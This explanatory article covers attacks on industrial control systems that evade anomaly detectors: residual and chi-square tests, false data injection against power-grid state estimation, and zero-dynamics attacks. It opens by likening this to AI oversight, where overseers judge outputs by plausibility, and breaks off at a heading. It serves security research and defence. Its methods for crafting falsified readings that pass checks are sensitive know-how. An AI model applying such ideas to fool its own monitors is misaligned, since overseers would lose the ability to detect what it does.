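# Attacks on control systems that anomaly detectors cannot see: zero dynamics, stealth below alarm thresholds, and the comparison with AI oversight

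## How a control system checks its own measurements

A control system keeps a physical process, such as the water level in a reservoir or the frequency of a power grid, close to where its operators want it. It measures the process, compares the measurements with a target and adjusts valves, pumps or generators accordingly, often every second. Many control systems also run an anomaly detector, a program that uses a model of the process to predict the next sensor readings and raises an alarm when the actual readings differ too much from the prediction. Engineers built these detectors to catch broken equipment. Researchers in control theory and computer security have since asked how well they work against an attacker who knows about them. Some attacks leave no trace in the measurements, and others stay within the tolerance that the detector has to allow for noise. A similar question arises for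 AI systems, because their overseers often have little way to judge an output except by whether it looks plausible.

### The plant and its model

*Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) describes a control loop as having four parts. The *plant* is the physical process. Sensors measure some of its quantities and send the measurements to a controller, usually a small industrial computer. The controller computes commands and sends them to the actuators, the valves, pumps and motors that act on the plant. The sensors then measure the result, and the cycle repeats.

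To predict a measurement one needs a model of the plant, and for a water tank the model is short. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, work with a room-size water treatment plant that serves as a testbed, and derive the model of one of its tanks from the fact that water does not vanish. Over one second the level $h$ changes by the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the area of the tank's base:

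$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{Q^{\text{in}}_k - Q^{\text{out}}_k}{\text{Area}}$$

The subscript $k$ is the time in seconds. If the base is 2 square metres and the outlet is shut, an inflow of 4 litres a second raises the level by 2 millimetres each second.

Control engineers write this and a great many other plants in one general form:

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + w_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k + v_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the *state*, the numbers that fully describe the plant at step $k$. For the tank, the state is just the level. The commands are $u_k$, which for the tank are the inflow and the outflow. $A$ describes how the state evolves without commands, and for the tank $A = 1$, because the level stays constant when both valves are shut. $B$ converts commands into changes of the state, so for the tank it contains $1/\text{Area}$ and $-1/\text{Area}$. The measurement is $y_k$, and $C$ specifies which parts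 of the state the sensors measure. If a gauge reads the level directly, $C = 1$.

The last two symbols stand for noise. The process noise $w_k$ covers anything that changes the level but isn't in the equation, such as ripples, evaporation, or a pump that delivers slightly less than its rating. The measurement noise $v_k$ is the error of the gauge.

With a single tank and a working gauge, the state and the measurement are nearly the same thing. If a second tank without a gauge sits above the first and drains into it, the state has two entries but the measurement still has one. $A$ becomes a two-by-two table of numbers, one of which gives the share of the upper tank's water that reaches the lower tank each second. $C$ becomes $[0 \;\; 1]$, which means that only the lower level is measured. The operator has to infer the upper level from how the lower level changes, and the inference is only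 as good as the model and the readings it uses.

The linear form is an approximation. Water drains through a hole at a rate proportional to the square root of its depth, so a linear model of a draining tank is accurate near the tank's normal operating level and less accurate further away. Some plants have no simple equation, so engineers fit a model to recorded data, which is called system identification. In another stage of the testbed, a pump doses water with acid. Urbina and colleagues first modeled this stage with a simple linear rule in which the acidity responds 35 time steps after the pump starts and 20 after it stops, and later fitted nonlinear models. A model's errors go into its noise terms, so a poor model forces the operator to tolerate larger discrepancies between predictions and measurements.

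### Predicting the next reading

The standard way to estimate a state that the sensors measure only in part is to run a copy of the model in software alongside the plant. The copy receives the same commands as the plant, and at each step the latest reading nudges it back toward reality. Engineers call this an *observer*:

$$\hat{x}_{k+1} = A\hat{x}_k + B u_k + L\,(y_k - C\hat{x}_k)$$

The hat marks an estimate. The model predicts the reading $C\hat{x}_k$, and the bracket is the *residual* $r_k$, the actual reading minus the predicted one. The gain $L$ sets how strongly the observer adjusts its estimate in response to the residual. A large gain makes the estimate follow measurement noise, while a small one leaves the model's errors largely uncorrected.

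A *Kalman filter* is the observer whose gain makes the average squared error of the estimate as small as possible, given how large the two kinds of noise are. Once it has settled down, three equations fix its behaviour. Write $W$ for the covariance of the process noise and $V$ for that of the measurement noise (a covariance is a table of how widely several quantities spread and how far they move together, and for a single quantity it is just the variance). Then

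$$P = APA^{T} + W - APC^{T}\Sigma^{-1}CPA^{T}, \qquad \Sigma = CPC^{T} + V, \qquad L = APC^{T}\Sigma^{-1}$$

where $P$ is the covariance of the estimation error and $\Sigma$ that of the residual.

For the single tank, these equations reduce to simple algebra. Suppose the process noise has a variance of 1 square millimetre and the gauge noise a variance of 2. The first equation becomes $P^2 = P + 2$, so $P = 2$, which gives $\Sigma = 4$ and $L = \tfrac12$. Each second the filter moves its estimate halfway from its prediction to the gauge reading. The residual has a standard deviation of 2 millimetres.

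That is more than the gauge's own error, which has a standard deviation of about 1.4 millimetres, because the residual also includes the filter's error. If $e_k$ is the gap between the true state and the estimate, then without any attack $r_k = Ce_k + v_k$, where $Ce_k$ is the filter's error and $v_k$ is the gauge's error. Fresh process noise disturbs the plant at every step, so the filter's error never dies out, and the gauge's error is new every time. A healthy plant's residuals therefore scatter around zero and almost never equal it. When the noise is Gaussian (follows a bell curve), so are the residuals, with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. Successive residuals of a Kalman filter are also uncorrelated, because the filter has already used everything in past readings that helps to predict the next one. This is why its residual is also called the *innovation*, meaning the new information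 in a reading.

### From residual to alarm

A detector turns this stream of small numbers into a yes or a no. With one sensor it could simply compare the residual with a limit. With several sensors it needs a common scale, since 6 millimetres is alarming from a gauge whose residuals usually stay within 2 and unremarkable from one that wanders by 10. The *chi-square detector* gets this scale by weighting the residual with the inverse of its covariance:

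$$z_k = r_k^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1} r_k$$

For the single tank, this is the squared residual divided by 4, so a residual of 2 millimetres scores 1 and a residual of 6 millimetres scores 9. For two independent gauges, the two scores add up. If the gauges tend to err in the same direction, the off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ account for this, and two high readings together give a lower score than one high and one low reading with errors of the same size.

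The detector alarms when $z_k$ exceeds a threshold, which the operator can choose without knowing anything more about the plant. Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017) explain in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* that dividing by the covariance removes the effect of the system's particular noise. In normal operation, $z_k$ follows a chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard bell-curve variables, with one degree of freedom per sensor and a mean equal to the number of sensors. The operator picks a false-alarm rate, the share of time steps on which the detector will alarm although nothing is wrong, and sets the threshold to the value that $z_k$ exceeds with that probability.

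With two sensors, the probability that $z_k$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ is $e^{-\tau/2}$, so a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ requires $\tau = -2\ln\alpha$. The threshold is 5.99 for a rate of 5%, 9.21 for 1% and 13.82 for 0.1%, matching the values in LibreTexts' *Table of Chi-square critical values*.

At one reading a second, there are 86,400 readings a day, so the 1% threshold produces 864 false alarms, or one every 100 seconds on average. Even the 0.1% threshold produces 86 a day. To get just one a day, the operator would have to raise the threshold to about 22.7. Because the statistic is a square, a residual would then need to be only 1.6 times as large as at the 1% threshold to set off the alarm. But the rate would fall to one a day only if the noise follows the bell curve that far out, which is a large assumption for real gauges. The higher threshold also leaves more room for attacks that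 stay below it.

Urbina and colleagues think the right number to report is the expected time between false alarms, not the false-alarm rate. An operator knows what an alarm every hour would mean for a shift, but can make little of a 0.1% rate without knowing how many decisions the detector makes and how common attacks are. At the 1% threshold, a plant that suffers one attack a year would have to pick it out from about 315,000 false alarms. A rate per reading also fits badly with detectors that accumulate evidence over many readings before they decide, such as CUSUM, which adds up residuals.

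A lasting sensor fault may show in the residual only briefly. Suppose that the gauge on the single tank slips and then reads 10 millimetres too high. The first residual is about 10 millimetres, well above the limit of 5.2 that a 1% rate implies for this gauge, and the detector alarms. But the filter then moves its estimate halfway toward the false reading, so the next residual averages 5 millimetres and the one after that 2.5. Within a few seconds the residuals look ordinary again, while the estimated level remains 10 millimetres too high. The operator gets one extra alarm, perhaps two, among 864 others that day. The error disappears from the residual because this tank does not return to a fixed level by itself, so a lasting shift in the readings is consistent with the model. In a plant that does return to a fixed level, part of the error would stay in the residual permanently.

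The method can detect crude tampering. In the acid-dosing stage of the testbed, the controller starts the acid pump when the pH rises above 7.05 and stops it when the pH falls below 6.95. Urbina and colleagues put a device on the network that reported a false high pH, so the pump kept running and the water became dangerously acidic. A detector that looked only at the current residual, with its threshold set for a false-alarm probability of 0.01, caught the attack. The researchers found this only slightly reassuring, because attacks that a detector catches are easy to invent and don't show how it would perform against an adversary who has studied it and chooses false readings to evade it. Fault detection was more than four decades old when Urbina and colleagues surveyed it, but its designers had planned for equipment failures and accidents, which do not adapt to the detector's threshold.

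### What an attacker can know, read and change

*A systems and control perspective of CPS security* (Dibaji, Pirani and colleagues, 2019) recounts two incidents that this literature cites often. In 2000 a disgruntled insider tampered with the control signals of sewage pumping stations in Maroochy Shire, Australia, and over about three months released a million litres of untreated sewage (MITRE's *Maroochy Water Breach* gives 800,000). In late 2009 the Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while it sent the monitoring stations a replay of readings it had recorded during stable operation.

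To reason about such cases in general, researchers treat an attack as an unknown signal that someone adds to the data. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, write

$$\tilde{u}_k = u_k + \Gamma^{u} b^{u}_k, \qquad \tilde{y}_k = y_k + \Gamma^{y} b^{y}_k$$

The controller sends the command $u_k$ and the actuator receives $\tilde{u}_k$. The sensor sends $y_k$ and the controller receives $\tilde{y}_k$. The attacker adds the signals $b^u_k$ and $b^y_k$, and the zeros and ones in the matrices $\Gamma^u$ and $\Gamma^y$ mark which channels the attacker can reach. An attack on the plant itself, such as a hole in the tank, adds a further term $Ff_k$ to the state equation. This term has the same mathematical form as an equipment fault.

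Almost any tampering with a measurement can be described as adding a value to it. An attacker who can read the true measurement can replace it with any other value by adding the difference between the two. Even a denial-of-service attack, which blocks data altogether, can be described this way. Many controllers reuse the last value received when a new one fails to arrive, so the attack in effect adds the difference between the old value and the new.

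In this model, the detector sits beside the controller, so it receives the measurement $\tilde{y}_k$ after any tampering and the command $u_k$ before any tampering. Neither the detector nor the controller has access to the true measurement or the command that reached the pump. A false level reading makes the controller open or close real valves, so an attacker who alters only data still moves water.

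Teixeira and colleagues classify attackers by three resources, and each kind of attack needs a different combination of them. The first is knowledge of the system, which includes the equations of the plant and possibly also the workings of the controller and the detector. The second, disclosure, is the ability to read sensor and actuator data during the attack. The third, disruption, is the ability to alter or block data or to interfere with the plant physically. Teixeira and colleagues formally define an attack policy as a rule that computes the attack signal at each step from the attacker's prior knowledge and the data read so far.

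| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Reads data | Alters or blocks data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | none | yes | no |
| Denial of service | none | no | blocks |
| Replay of recorded readings | none for the data part | yes | yes |
| Bias injection (a constant false offset, slowly introduced) | limited | no | yes |
| Zero-dynamics attack (a signal worked out in advance from the plant's equations) | exact, plant only | no | yes, actuators |
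| Covert attack | exact, whole system | yes | yes, all channels |

The table shows that an attacker can stay well hidden without access to everything. A zero-dynamics attacker needs exact knowledge of the plant, but reads no data and doesn't need to know anything about the detector.

The obvious defence is to protect the data. Computer security has three classical goals, which Dibaji and colleagues match to the attacker's abilities. Confidentiality keeps outsiders from reading data, integrity keeps them from changing it and availability keeps them from blocking it. Encryption protects confidentiality. Authentication protects integrity by proving which device sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. Both would help in many installations. The water testbed's network had no authentication, so the researchers' device could rewrite readings in transit.

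None of the three goals addresses an attacker's knowledge of the plant. Encrypting readings does not erase what a former engineer remembers of the pipes and pumps. Authentication verifies the sender of a number but does not establish that the number is true. Urbina and colleagues point out that someone who has taken over a sensor, actuator or controller can send false values in traffic that looks entirely normal. If the device holds a cryptographic key, the false values will carry a valid signature. An insider may have legitimate access from the start. Dibaji and colleagues cite an estimate that insiders aid 70 to 80% of attacks, but the figure covers cyberattacks in general. It presumably includes employees who were only careless, since they attribute two thirds of attacks to phishing emails in the same passage.

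Physical attacks bypass the network. Teixeira and colleagues mention an experiment in which attackers pumped water out of an irrigation system and falsified the level measurements to cover the loss. Cryptography can make the falsification harder if it happens between the gauge and the controller. It does not help if someone tampers with the gauge itself, and it cannot stop attackers from pumping out the water.

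## What it means for an attack to be undetectable

A detector may miss an attack because its threshold is too high or its test is too crude. With the single tank's alarm limit at 5.2 millimetres, an attack that holds every residual at 3 millimetres is *stealthy* against the chi-square detector, which never raises an alarm, but a CUSUM detector would soon raise one. Other attacks produce measurements that a healthy plant could also have produced, so no detector can catch them.

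### Two histories with the same measurements

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, turn this idea into a definition. Write $y(x_0, u, t)$ for the measurements at time $t$ when the plant starts in state $x_0$ and the attack signal $u$ acts on it. The attack is *undetectable* if there are initial states $x_1$ and $x_2$ with

$$y(x_1, u, t) = y(x_2, 0, t) \quad \text{for all } t.$$

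The left side is what the operator receives from an attacked plant that starts in $x_1$, and the right side is what the operator would receive from an unattacked plant that starts in $x_2$. If the two are equal, any procedure that works from the measurements gets the same input in both cases and must return the same result. It therefore either misses the attack or also raises an alarm when the plant is healthy. The operator's commands drop out of the comparison because, in a linear model, they add the same amount to both sides.

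The definition allows two different initial states because the operator learns the state only through the measurements. Suppose the tank's gauge has read 10 millimetres too high ever since the monitor started. A tank that began at 500 millimetres produces the same readings as a healthy tank that began at 510 and had the same inflow and outflow, so no analysis of the readings can tell the two tanks apart. If the gauge instead slips halfway through the record, no healthy tank could produce that record, whatever its starting level, because no inflow accounts for the sudden jump.

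The mathematical model leaves out noise and assumes an attacker who knows the plant's equations, can read its whole state at all times and has unlimited computing power. A proof that a plant admits no undetectable attack is therefore a strong guarantee, since it holds even against this attacker. Proving that such an attack exists shows less about the practical risk, because a real attacker may lack the knowledge or access to carry it out. In a linear model, an attack that is undetectable without noise stays undetectable with it, because noise adds the same amount to the output with and without the attack. Its presence also lets the attacker disguise an attack as noise.

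### Static, dynamic and active monitors

How much an attacker can hide depends on the information the monitor uses, so Pasqualetti and colleagues define undetectability relative to a class of monitors. An attack is undetectable for a class if no monitor in that class detects it.

A *static* monitor uses only the matrix $C$ and examines each set of readings separately, for example to detect two gauges that contradict each other. A *dynamic* monitor also uses the equations of motion and the whole history of readings. The Kalman filter with a chi-square test is a dynamic monitor, because its prediction for the next second depends on all the data it has received. An *active* monitor is a dynamic monitor that also feeds its own test signal into the system. This exposes some attacks, such as replayed readings, but Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that it doesn't change whether undetectable attacks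 exist.

An attack that escapes all dynamic monitors also escapes all static ones, since a static monitor uses only part of the information available to a dynamic one. However, many attacks that escape all static monitors can be detected by a dynamic one.

### What a single set of readings can reveal

Let $a$ be what the attacker adds to the readings at a given moment, so that the monitor receives $\tilde{y} = Cx + a$. The *range* of $C$ is the set of all vectors of the form $Cx$, which are the readings that some state of the plant would produce. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that the attack passes every static monitor if and only if $a$ lies in the range of $C$ at each moment the monitor checks.

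The proof takes a few lines. The monitor first looks for the state that fits the readings best in the least-squares sense, which is $C^{\dagger}\tilde{y}$, where $C^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $C$. That state would produce the readings $CC^{\dagger}\tilde{y}$. In geometric terms, $CC^{\dagger}$ projects the received readings onto the nearest point of the range. The residual is what the projection leaves over:

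$$r = \tilde{y} - CC^{\dagger}\tilde{y} = (I - CC^{\dagger})(Cx + a) = (I - CC^{\dagger})\,a.$$

The last step holds because $Cx$ is already in the range, so the projection leaves it unchanged. The residual therefore depends only on the falsification $a$, and it is zero exactly when $a$ is also in the range. No static test can detect such an attack, because some state would produce the same readings without any falsification.

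Take three meters on a pipe junction. Two of them measure the flows in two incoming pipes, and the third measures the flow in the outgoing pipe, which is their sum:

$$C = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

With true flows of 2 and 3, the correct readings are (2, 3, 5). If an attacker changes only the last meter and sends (2, 3, 9), the best-fitting flows are about 3.33 and 4.33, which would sum to 7.67. Each reading differs from its fitted value by 1.33, so the monitor raises an alarm. The readings (4, 5, 9) contain the same false total but fit flows of 4 and 5 exactly, so the residual is zero. Here the attacker has added (2, 2, 4) to the correct readings, which is itself a set of readings that the meters could produce.

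The attacker doesn't need to falsify all three meters, because the readings (6, 3, 9) also add up and leave the second meter unchanged. In general, the smallest number of readings that an attacker must falsify is the smallest number of nonzero entries in any nonzero vector of the range, which is two here. Protecting one meter does not prevent this, because the attacker can falsify the other two so that the readings still add up. Protecting any two meters rules out hidden falsification, because two correct readings determine both flows.

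A static monitor is even worse at detecting attacks on the plant itself, because it only checks whether the meters agree with each other. If someone opens a valve and raises the first flow from 2 to 4, accurate meters read (4, 3, 7), which is consistent. In the formula, $a$ is zero and so is the residual, whatever the attacker has done to the state.

### False data in the control room of a power grid

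The best-known application is to electricity grids, where a control centre uses readings of power flows across the network to estimate the voltage at every *bus*, a junction where lines, generators and consumers connect. In a common simplification, the state is the list of voltage angles, and the power on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends. The readings are then $z = Hx + e$, where $H$ corresponds to $C$ and $e$ is the meters' error. There are more meters than angles, and engineers use the surplus to catch faulty meters. They compute the best-fitting state $\hat{x}$ and suspect bad data if the length of the residual, $\lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert$, exceeds a threshold set using the chi-square distribution.

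By 2009 power engineers had several methods for finding multiple errors that mask one another, and it seemed that these would also catch deliberate falsehoods. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, pointed out that all these methods start from the same residual. If the attacker's additions have the form $Hc$ for some vector $c$, the estimate shifts from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x} + c$, and the new residual is

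$$z + Hc - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}.$$

The residual is the same as it would have been without the attack, including the noise. The false readings pass the test exactly when the real ones would have, so a stricter threshold causes more false alarms without helping the operator detect the attack. The test also doesn't limit the size of the error, since the attacker can make $c$ as large as they like.

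To find out how many meters an attacker would need, Liu and colleagues simulated five standard test grids, from one with 9 buses, 8 unknown angles and 27 meters up to one with 300 buses, 299 unknown angles and 1,122 meters. They first drew sets of meters at random and checked whether an attacker who controlled only those meters could falsify anything unnoticed. With 30% of the meters, the attacker could do so in about 60% of the draws on the 300-bus grid but only about 10% on the 118-bus grid. To be nearly certain of success, the attacker needed 40% of the meters on the larger grid and 60% on the smaller one. An attacker who wanted to distort one particular angle had a success rate above 60% only with more than 70% of the meters. To be certain of being able to falsify something, whichever meters they control, an attacker needs one more meter than the surplus of meters over unknowns, which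 is 824 of the 1,122 meters on the largest grid and two of the three at the pipe junction.

An attacker who can choose the meters needs far fewer, and four were enough in all five grids. Each angle affects only the meters at its own bus and those nearby, so a false angle at the most thinly connected points changes very few readings. The number therefore barely depends on the size of the grid. Distorting one chosen angle while leaving the others intact typically took about ten meters, and always fewer than forty, even on the 300-bus grid.

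### How realistic the attack is

These numbers are for an attacker who knows $H$, which depends on how the grid is currently wired and on the electrical properties of its lines. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) raised the main objections themselves in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, a longer version of the same work. The wiring changes often, through planned maintenance and sudden outages, and normally only the control centre has the current configuration. Many meters stand in guarded substations. The linear model is inaccurate for large grids, and experienced operators may notice something odd. The three had warned in 2009 of possible blackouts over large areas, but in 2011 they concluded that the attack posed no immediate threat to real grids.

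An attacker may not need an accurate model of the system to avoid detection. *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (Teixeira, Dán and colleagues, 2010) tested the attack on real control-room software, which ran a virtual grid of 27 buses and used the full nonlinear equations. The simulated attacker had only a simplified linear model that ignored the grid's current operating state, and tried to falsify the power reading on one line, nominally 260 megawatts. When the attacker changed that reading alone, the software let an error of 20 megawatts pass but caught and removed errors above 30 megawatts. When the attacker made coordinated changes to seven readings at five substations, errors of up to 150 megawatts raised no bad-data alarm. At 200 megawatts, the estimation program could no longer find a solution.

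The false data did show up in the control centre's contingency analysis, which works out what would happen if a line or generator failed. Its warnings rose from 2 without an attack to 10 at 100 megawatts and 27 at 150. But these warnings indicate a strained grid, not false readings, so an operator who trusted them might take corrective action against a problem that didn't exist. Teixeira and colleagues also conceded that, although the model was crude, their attacker knew the network in some detail and had access to several substations, and that someone with those resources could probably do worse.

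*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) extends the theoretical limit to the nonlinear equations. In the nonlinear case, the readings that some state would produce form a curved surface instead of a flat range, and the residual measures the distance from that surface. The paper shows that false readings on or very near the surface escape any residual test, however the attacker obtained them. This matters in practice because residual tests are still the main check in grid control rooms.

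Access to meters is a harder constraint. An outsider rarely gains control of every sensor, and the altered values have to agree with all the readings the attacker cannot change. Studies that ignore this can overstate an attack's reach, as Islam and Takiddin (2026) note in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*. In the control-room experiment, the number of readings an attacker had to falsify depended on the target measurement. It was three or four for about a third of the measurements and between six and ten for another third, while some measurements were impossible to falsify unnoticed. Adding meters raised these numbers, but every measurement that had been open to attack remained so.

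Even undetected false data does physical damage only if somebody acts on it. The survey *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) describes the usual fear that an operator misled about the state of the grid will take steps that endanger it. Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015), in *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack on Power System State Estimation*, found in simulation that this could happen. False data made electricity demand appear to have moved from one place to another, the control centre adjusted its generators' output to match, and the change overloaded transmission lines.

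Five years later, Sankar and Kosut were among the researchers who largely withdrew the warning. Large grids normally follow the N-1 reliability rule, which requires every line to stay within its limits even if any one component fails. *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks to Cause Physical Consequences* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) included this rule in a simulated Texas grid with 2,000 buses. Attacks of the earlier design caused no overloads, even at peak demand. In one test, the attacker's model predicted that a transformer loaded to about 77% of its rating would exceed its limit, but the actual flow didn't change. The earlier model had assumed that the control centre would run lines up to their limits, whereas the N-1 rule keeps capacity in reserve.

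Chu and colleagues then assumed that the attacker knew everything about the control centre's software. The redesigned attacks could overload lines, but only after some component had failed, so the attacker would have to cause a physical outage as well as control the meters in a large part of the grid. The researchers judged this conceivable for an extremely sophisticated attacker. The detector missed the false data in every case, so the protection came from running the grid with a margin that doesn't depend on the data being true.

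### What the time history adds

A static monitor accepts any sequence of readings as long as each set is consistent by itself. With one gauge on one tank, it accepts anything, since every number is a possible water level. It would accept a reading of 500 millimetres followed a second later by 800. A dynamic monitor uses the tank's equation, which rules out a rise of 300 millimetres in one second at any ordinary inflow. It can also detect some attacks on the plant. If 4 litres a second flow in and someone drills a hole that lets out 6, the level falls by 1 millimetre a second when it should be rising by 2, so the monitor can detect the leak from accurate readings.

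To deceive a dynamic monitor, an attacker must present a full sequence of states that a healthy plant could have followed. Each false state must lead to the next under the equations that govern the plant, which is possible only if the attack excites the plant's *zero dynamics*, motion that produces no output.

Power companies did not use the measurement history because, for a long time, communication lines were too slow to deliver continuous measurements to the control centre, and an accurate model of how a grid changes from moment to moment was hard to obtain (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2011, *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks*). Engineers also considered the dynamic problem much harder to solve. By 2011, faster communications and synchronised sensors called phasor measurement units had made it possible to overcome the practical obstacles.

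Pasqualetti and colleagues compared static and dynamic monitors on the 14-bus test grid that Liu, Ning and Reiter had used. The monitor received the power entering or leaving the grid at every bus, the power on every line, and the rotor angle of one generator. The attacker could falsify any of these readings except the rotor angle, but could not interfere with the grid itself. Falsifying four readings was enough to evade a static monitor, but a dynamic monitor could detect every attack, even if the attacker falsified all the readings except the angle.

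The dynamic monitor's advantage depends entirely on that one trusted angle. At any single moment the angle reveals little about the rest of the grid, so a static monitor can't use it to check distant meters. But the generators affect one another through the lines, so the way one rotor moves over time depends on the state of all the others. A dynamic monitor can therefore reconstruct the state of the entire grid from an exact record of the angle and check every other reading against that state. If the attacker could falsify the angle too, they could send the readings of a healthy grid that had started from a different state, and by the definition of undetectability no dynamic monitor could detect the attack.

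## Zero dynamics: motion that leaves no trace in the output

To deceive a dynamic monitor, an attacker has to change the plant's state without changing anything the sensors measure. Many plants allow this. For example, two identical tanks might stand side by side, joined by a pipe near the bottom. The first tank has a gauge and a pump. The second has neither, so the operator can only infer its level. In each time step, water flows from the fuller tank to the other, so the fuller tank's level falls and the other's rises, each by a tenth of the difference between them.

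Suppose the hidden tank stands 100 millimetres above its normal level while the gauged tank is at normal. The pipe would then raise the gauged tank by 10 millimetres in one step. If someone slows the pump by exactly that amount, the gauge doesn't move. The hidden tank has now dropped to 90 millimetres above normal, so in the next step the pipe would raise the gauged tank by 9 millimetres, and the pump has to be slowed by 9 instead of 10. The hidden level then falls to 81 and 73 while the gauge still reads normal.

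This motion is the plant's *zero dynamics*. "Zero" refers to the output, measured as a deviation from its normal value. *Zero-dynamics Attack, Variations, and Countermeasures* (Shim, Back and colleagues, 2021) defines zero dynamics as the motion that remains when a suitable starting state and a suitable input together hold the output at zero. Both are needed, because the gauge would move if the hidden tank held a surplus while the pump ran normally, or if the pump slowed without that surplus.

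### The visible part and the hidden part

For a plant with one input and one output, a change of coordinates called the *normal form* separates the hidden motion from the rest. In continuous time, where a dot marks a rate of change, it looks like this:

$$y = x_1, \qquad \dot{x}_1 = x_2, \quad \dots, \quad \dot{x}_{r-1} = x_r,$$

$$\dot{x}_r = \phi^{T} x + \phi_z^{T} z + b\,u, \qquad \dot{z} = S z + p\,y.$$

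The visible part $x = (x_1, \dots, x_r)$ consists of the output and its successive time derivatives, stopping before the first derivative in which the input $u$ appears. The remaining state variables make up $z$. The input does not act on $z$ directly, and $z$ influences the output only through the term $\phi_z^{T} z$.

If the output stays at zero, its rates of change are also zero, so the whole visible part is zero. The equation for $\dot{x}_r$ then reduces to $0 = \phi_z^{T} z + b\,u$, so the input must be $u = -\phi_z^{T} z / b$. The last equation becomes $\dot{z} = Sz$. The matrix $S$ therefore completely determines the hidden motion, and the input only cancels the effect that $z$ would otherwise have on the output.

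The two tanks have this form in discrete time. The visible part is the gauged level, and $z$ is the hidden level. $\phi_z = 0.1$ is the share of the hidden surplus that comes through the pipe, and $S = 0.9$ is the share that stays behind.

Retuning the controller does not help, because feedback cannot change $S$. The controller acts through $u$, which doesn't appear in the equation for $z$, and it has no deviation to react to while the output stays at zero. If the visible part includes all the state variables, the plant has no $z$ and no hidden motion, although digital sampling can introduce some.

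### Invariant zeros

With several actuators and sensors the normal form becomes unwieldy, and it is easier to look directly for hidden motions of the simplest kind, those that grow or shrink by a fixed factor $\nu$ at each step. Let the state be $x_k = \nu^k x_0$ and the attacker's addition to the commands $a_k = \nu^k g$. The plant's equations then require $\nu x_0 = A x_0 + B g$, and a silent output requires $C x_0 = 0$. Both conditions fit into one equation:

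$$M(\nu) \begin{bmatrix} x_0 \\ g \end{bmatrix} = 0, \qquad \text{where} \quad M(\nu) = \begin{bmatrix} A - \nu I & B \\ C & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

$M(\nu)$ is the *system matrix*. In the ordinary case, its columns are independent for most values of $\nu$, so the only solution is $x_0 = 0$, $g = 0$, which means no motion. An *invariant zero* is a value of $\nu$ at which the columns become dependent, so the matrix loses rank and a nonzero solution exists.

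The state direction $x_0$ gives the proportions in which the parts of the plant deviate from normal. For instance, the level in one tank might rise 2 millimetres for every millimetre it falls in another. The input direction $g$ gives the matching proportions among the actuators. Teixeira and colleagues prove that the state never leaves the line through $x_0$, so the deviation changes in size but keeps its proportions. A complex $\nu$ describes a hidden oscillation whose size is multiplied by $|\nu|$ at each step.

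For the two tanks, with the gauged level listed first, the system matrix is

$$M(\nu) = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 - \nu & 0.1 & 1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 - \nu & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Its determinant is $\nu - 0.9$, so the only invariant zero is 0.9. The state direction is $(0, 1)$, so only the hidden tank deviates. The input direction is $-0.1$, so the pump reduces its delivery by a tenth of that deviation.

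An attack signal has to follow the zero dynamics to stay hidden. *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (2025), which deals with nonlinear plants, notes that monitoring the output can reveal one that does not.

### The theorem on dynamic monitors

Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that undetectable attacks and invariant zeros always come together. Fix a set $K$ of places where the attacker can intervene, which may include actuators, sensors and the plant itself. Let $B_K$ describe how these interventions act on the state and $D_K$ how they act on the readings. An attack through $K$ that no dynamic monitor can detect exists if and only if there are a number $s$, a vector $g$ and a nonzero state $x$ with

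$$(sI - A)\,x = B_K\, g, \qquad C x + D_K\, g = 0.$$

In other words, the system from the attacked places to the measurements must have an invariant zero.

The main step of the proof is a subtraction. An undetectable attack satisfies $y(x_1, u, t) = y(x_2, 0, t)$ at all times. In a linear plant, the difference between two possible histories, here the attacked one and the healthy one, is itself a possible history. Its starting state is $x_1 - x_2$, its attack signal is $u - 0 = u$ and its output is the difference between two identical sets of readings:

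$$y(x_1 - x_2,\, u,\, t) = 0 \quad \text{for all } t.$$

So the attack signal, combined with the right starting state, produces motion with no output, which is zero dynamics. Conversely, adding any such motion to any healthy history gives an attacked history with exactly the same readings as the healthy one.

Pasqualetti and colleagues use an older result from control theory to get from hidden motion to an invariant zero. If a linear plant has any hidden motion, it has some that grows or shrinks at a fixed rate.

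The theorem also shows how many places an attacker must tamper with. For a state direction $x$ and rate $s$, these are one state equation for each nonzero entry of $(sI - A)x$ and one reading for each nonzero entry of $Cx$. In the two-tank plant, the direction $(0, 1)$ with $s = 0.9$ requires one state equation and no readings, so control of the water entering the gauged tank is enough. With the direction $(1, 1)$ and $s = 1$, the attacker only has to falsify the gauge, which makes both levels seem too high by the same constant amount. This is the case of the gauge in the last section, which had read 10 millimetres too high ever since the monitor started.

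The result has held up. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) still describes zero-dynamics attacks as perfectly stealthy against any detector that works from output residuals. But the theorem concerns only whether a hidden motion exists, and an undetectable motion may be harmless.

### Growth and decay

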